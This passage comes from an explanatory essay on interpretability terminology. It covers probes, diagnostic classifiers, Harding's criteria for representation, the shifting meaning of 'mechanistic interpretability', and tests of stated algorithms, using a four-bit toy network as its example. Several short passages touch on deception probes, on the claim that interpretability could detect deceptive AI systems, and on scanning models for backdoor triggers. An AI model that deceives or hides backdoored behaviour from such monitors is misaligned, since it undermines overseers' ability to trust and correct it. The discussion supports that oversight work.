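"Probe" can also mean a question or set of prompts that tests a model through its inputs and outputs, without examining its activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 paper on "decompositional probes" as an example of this kind of testing. A correct answer shows that the model can use the information, but not where the information is. A trained classifier can show where the information is readable even if the model never uses it, so high classifier accuracy doesn't show that the model would answer correctly if asked.

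Circuit probing searches the network's own neurons for those that compute a variable. It can fail where an ordinary probe succeeds, because the ordinary probe can compute the variable itself. Researchers also "probe" a network's inductive bias by checking which rule it tends to apply after a few examples. A poor result on this test is evidence about what the network learns easily, but the relevant information may still be in its activations.

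The trained classifier has other names. Hupkes and colleagues called it a "diagnostic classifier", and *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) describes software for "auxiliary diagnostic classification". An "activation monitor" is often the same tool, used to watch a model while it runs. A "concept activation vector" is the direction of a linear probe's weights, which is perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary.

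"Decoder" is the most confusing of these names. Neuroscientists use it for the classifier that researchers train, but Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses it for the network's own layers after the activation under study. In neuroscience, "the decoder extracts the subject's number" means that a trained classifier can read the number from the activation, while in Harding's terms it means that the network's later layers use the number.

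### Encode, represent and know

Harding notes that in machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. Every network has representations in this sense, whatever a probe finds. Saying that an activation represents a particular property is a stronger claim, and authors disagree about what it requires.

Some researchers treat a property as represented if it can be decoded. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a strong assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Probe accuracies across BERT's layers were the basis for an influential argument that BERT processes surface features first, then grammar, then meaning. The accuracies show where each property is easiest to decode, but they don't show that BERT uses grammatical information to compute meaning.

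*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses philosophical theories that support the lenient view. On these theories, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. If such a theory is right, a successful probe is direct evidence that a model represents something. But the idle units of the four-bit network would then represent D1, even though D1 has no effect on any answer.

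"Information" is also ambiguous. Pimentel and colleagues use it to mean everything the best possible probe could extract, whereas *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a chosen family of probes can extract beyond a baseline.

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property in a given task:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
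- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe shows only that an activation carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding would reduce it, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, Harding requires the change to make every plausible successful probe less certain, not just the one the researchers trained.

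The third criterion is meant to explain errors. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT represents parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly. The researcher could test the explanation by changing the activation so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT classifies the sentence as grammatical.

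*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes.

Geiger and colleagues apply Harding's criteria to algorithm M. B2 carries information about whether the last two bits are equal, and M uses it to compute the answer. If someone sets B2 to 0 when the bits are equal, B2 misrepresents them and the answer is wrong. In the network, h3 and h4 have the same role. The idle units meet the first criterion for D1 because they carry information about it, but they fail the second because the network doesn't use that information.

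The case is less clear when a network fits an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a network behaves like M except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We could explain its wrong answer by saying that it runs M but misrepresents that pair. But a variant of M that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and under that variant the network misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we can prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

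Some definitions of representation require that an algorithm use it. For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, representations have a relation to the world that a system can exploit, such as correlation, and they also interact in the system's internal algorithms. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, says that relations between activations represent relations between things only if the network's computations exploit those relations between activations. Language models arrange the months in a circle. On Mallory's account, the circle represents the order of the months only if some calculation uses their positions relative to each other. When Llama adds months, it appears to add ordinary numbers instead.

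"Know" and "use" can mislead in similar ways. Someone who writes "the model knows it is lying" may mean only that a probe separates lies from honest answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires more before a probe can be said to have found a belief, including evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Components that respond to the same tokens can also do different jobs. In *Detection vs. Execution*, Jiang (2026) reports that two sets of heads in Mamba-2 respond strongly to tokens that mark boundaries, a larger set that detects the tokens and a smaller set that executes the corresponding computation.

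### Mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic interpretability". Whether a study that only trains a linear probe is mechanistic depends on which one a speaker has in mind:

| Sense | What it covers | Does a probe alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
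| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that formed around the term | Depends on the authors |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes |

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 while studying image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from maps of the pixels that affect a classifier's decision. Researchers who worked on language had been training probes since 2016. When Olah's community turned to language models in 2021, it took up many of the same questions and methods, often without knowing the earlier work. It then became hard to separate mechanistic work from other interpretability research on technical grounds. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper it credited with the technique that way.

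Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what followed it. Under the strict definition, an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the result into a prediction.

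A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, shows that the disagreement continues. The opening post says that “mechanistic interpretability” used to mean reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms and now covers any use of a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. It quotes a similarly broad definition from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

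One commenter asked whether people really apply the term "mechanistic interpretability" to linear probes that are unrelated to mechanisms, and said that doing so would be "perverse". The commenter would reserve the term for studying how a network computes something useful, and use plain "interpretability" for examining weights and activations more generally. Another participant replied "Yep" and linked to the posters of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reply probably dates from mid-2026 or later, because *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) gives 12 June as the planned date for decisions on papers and July for the event.

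The posters are good evidence of how people use the term, but a study's inclusion in the workshop does not show that it found a mechanism. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which is broad enough to include both sides. They designed the programme partly to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Critics also use the term broadly. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) complains that papers with this label typically report a correlation or a "cheating direction" in a model.

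The change of meaning can mislead readers of older work. The LessWrong post gives the example of an early claim that mechanistic interpretability would make it possible to detect deceptive AI systems. Whoever made that claim may have meant detection by fully reverse-engineering a network's computation. A deception probe with a high AUROC is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it does not fulfil the claim in that sense.

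Davies and Khakzar suggest a clearer division between semantic interpretation, the study of which properties a model represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on them. Probing belongs to the first kind, though they too include whether the model uses a property as well as whether it represents it.

### Algorithm and implement

People can describe the same algorithm in more or less detail, and descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true of one program. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a version with a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a program that runs Adam also has to fix details such as the learning rate.

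In the four-bit task, M and R both compare two pairs of bits and then compare the results. Described only in those terms, they are the same algorithm, and there is nothing for the swap experiments to distinguish. They differ only when the description specifies which bits form a pair. At the other extreme, one could call the network's entire calculation its algorithm. Davies and Khakzar regard this as trivial because it leaves out what the activations stand for.

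"Implement" has two senses. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the representations and algorithm it uses, and their implementation in a physical or software medium. Implementation is the most detailed of his three levels of description. Geiger and colleagues use "implement" for causal abstraction, a relation between two levels, so what a network implements in their sense depends on which alignment maps they allow.

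People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a network "does search", as in the case of the Sokoban network. To find out whether they disagree about more than the word, both sides could list the variables they expect to find and predict what would happen if someone changed them. If their predictions are identical, the measurements cannot settle the dispute.

Researchers have no common name for methods that test a stated algorithm. Geiger and colleagues list "resampling ablation" as another name for an interchange intervention, although the method replaces a value instead of deleting it. A study that uses "activation patching" does not necessarily test a stated algorithm. Jenner and colleagues used it on the chess network without first specifying a complete algorithm.

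"Scan" would be a misleading name for these tests. In computer security, scanning a model usually means searching it for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The person running the scan doesn't know the trigger in advance and hopes to find any that exists. An algorithm test checks only for the algorithms that researchers specify, so a negative result doesn't rule out any others.

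### Matching the wording to the evidence

More precise wording avoids most of these problems. The table lists four claims in order of strength, using the four-bit network (including its idle units) as an example.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The property "can be read from" the activations | A probe predicts it on suitable held-out inputs and beats relevant baselines | True of both B1 and D1 in the first layer |
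| The output "depends on" the property | Changing the property alters the output more than comparable random changes do, and checks rule out damage to other properties | True of B1, false of D1 in the idle units |
| The network "behaves under swaps as algorithm A predicts" | Swaps on new pairs of inputs match A's predictions, with the alignment map and the types of input and swap stated | True of M, but also of R if any alignment map is allowed |
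| The network "runs A rather than the rivals tested" | A passes swaps for which the rivals predict different outputs, and the rivals fail under the same limits on alignment maps | True of M against R if maps may only select whole units |
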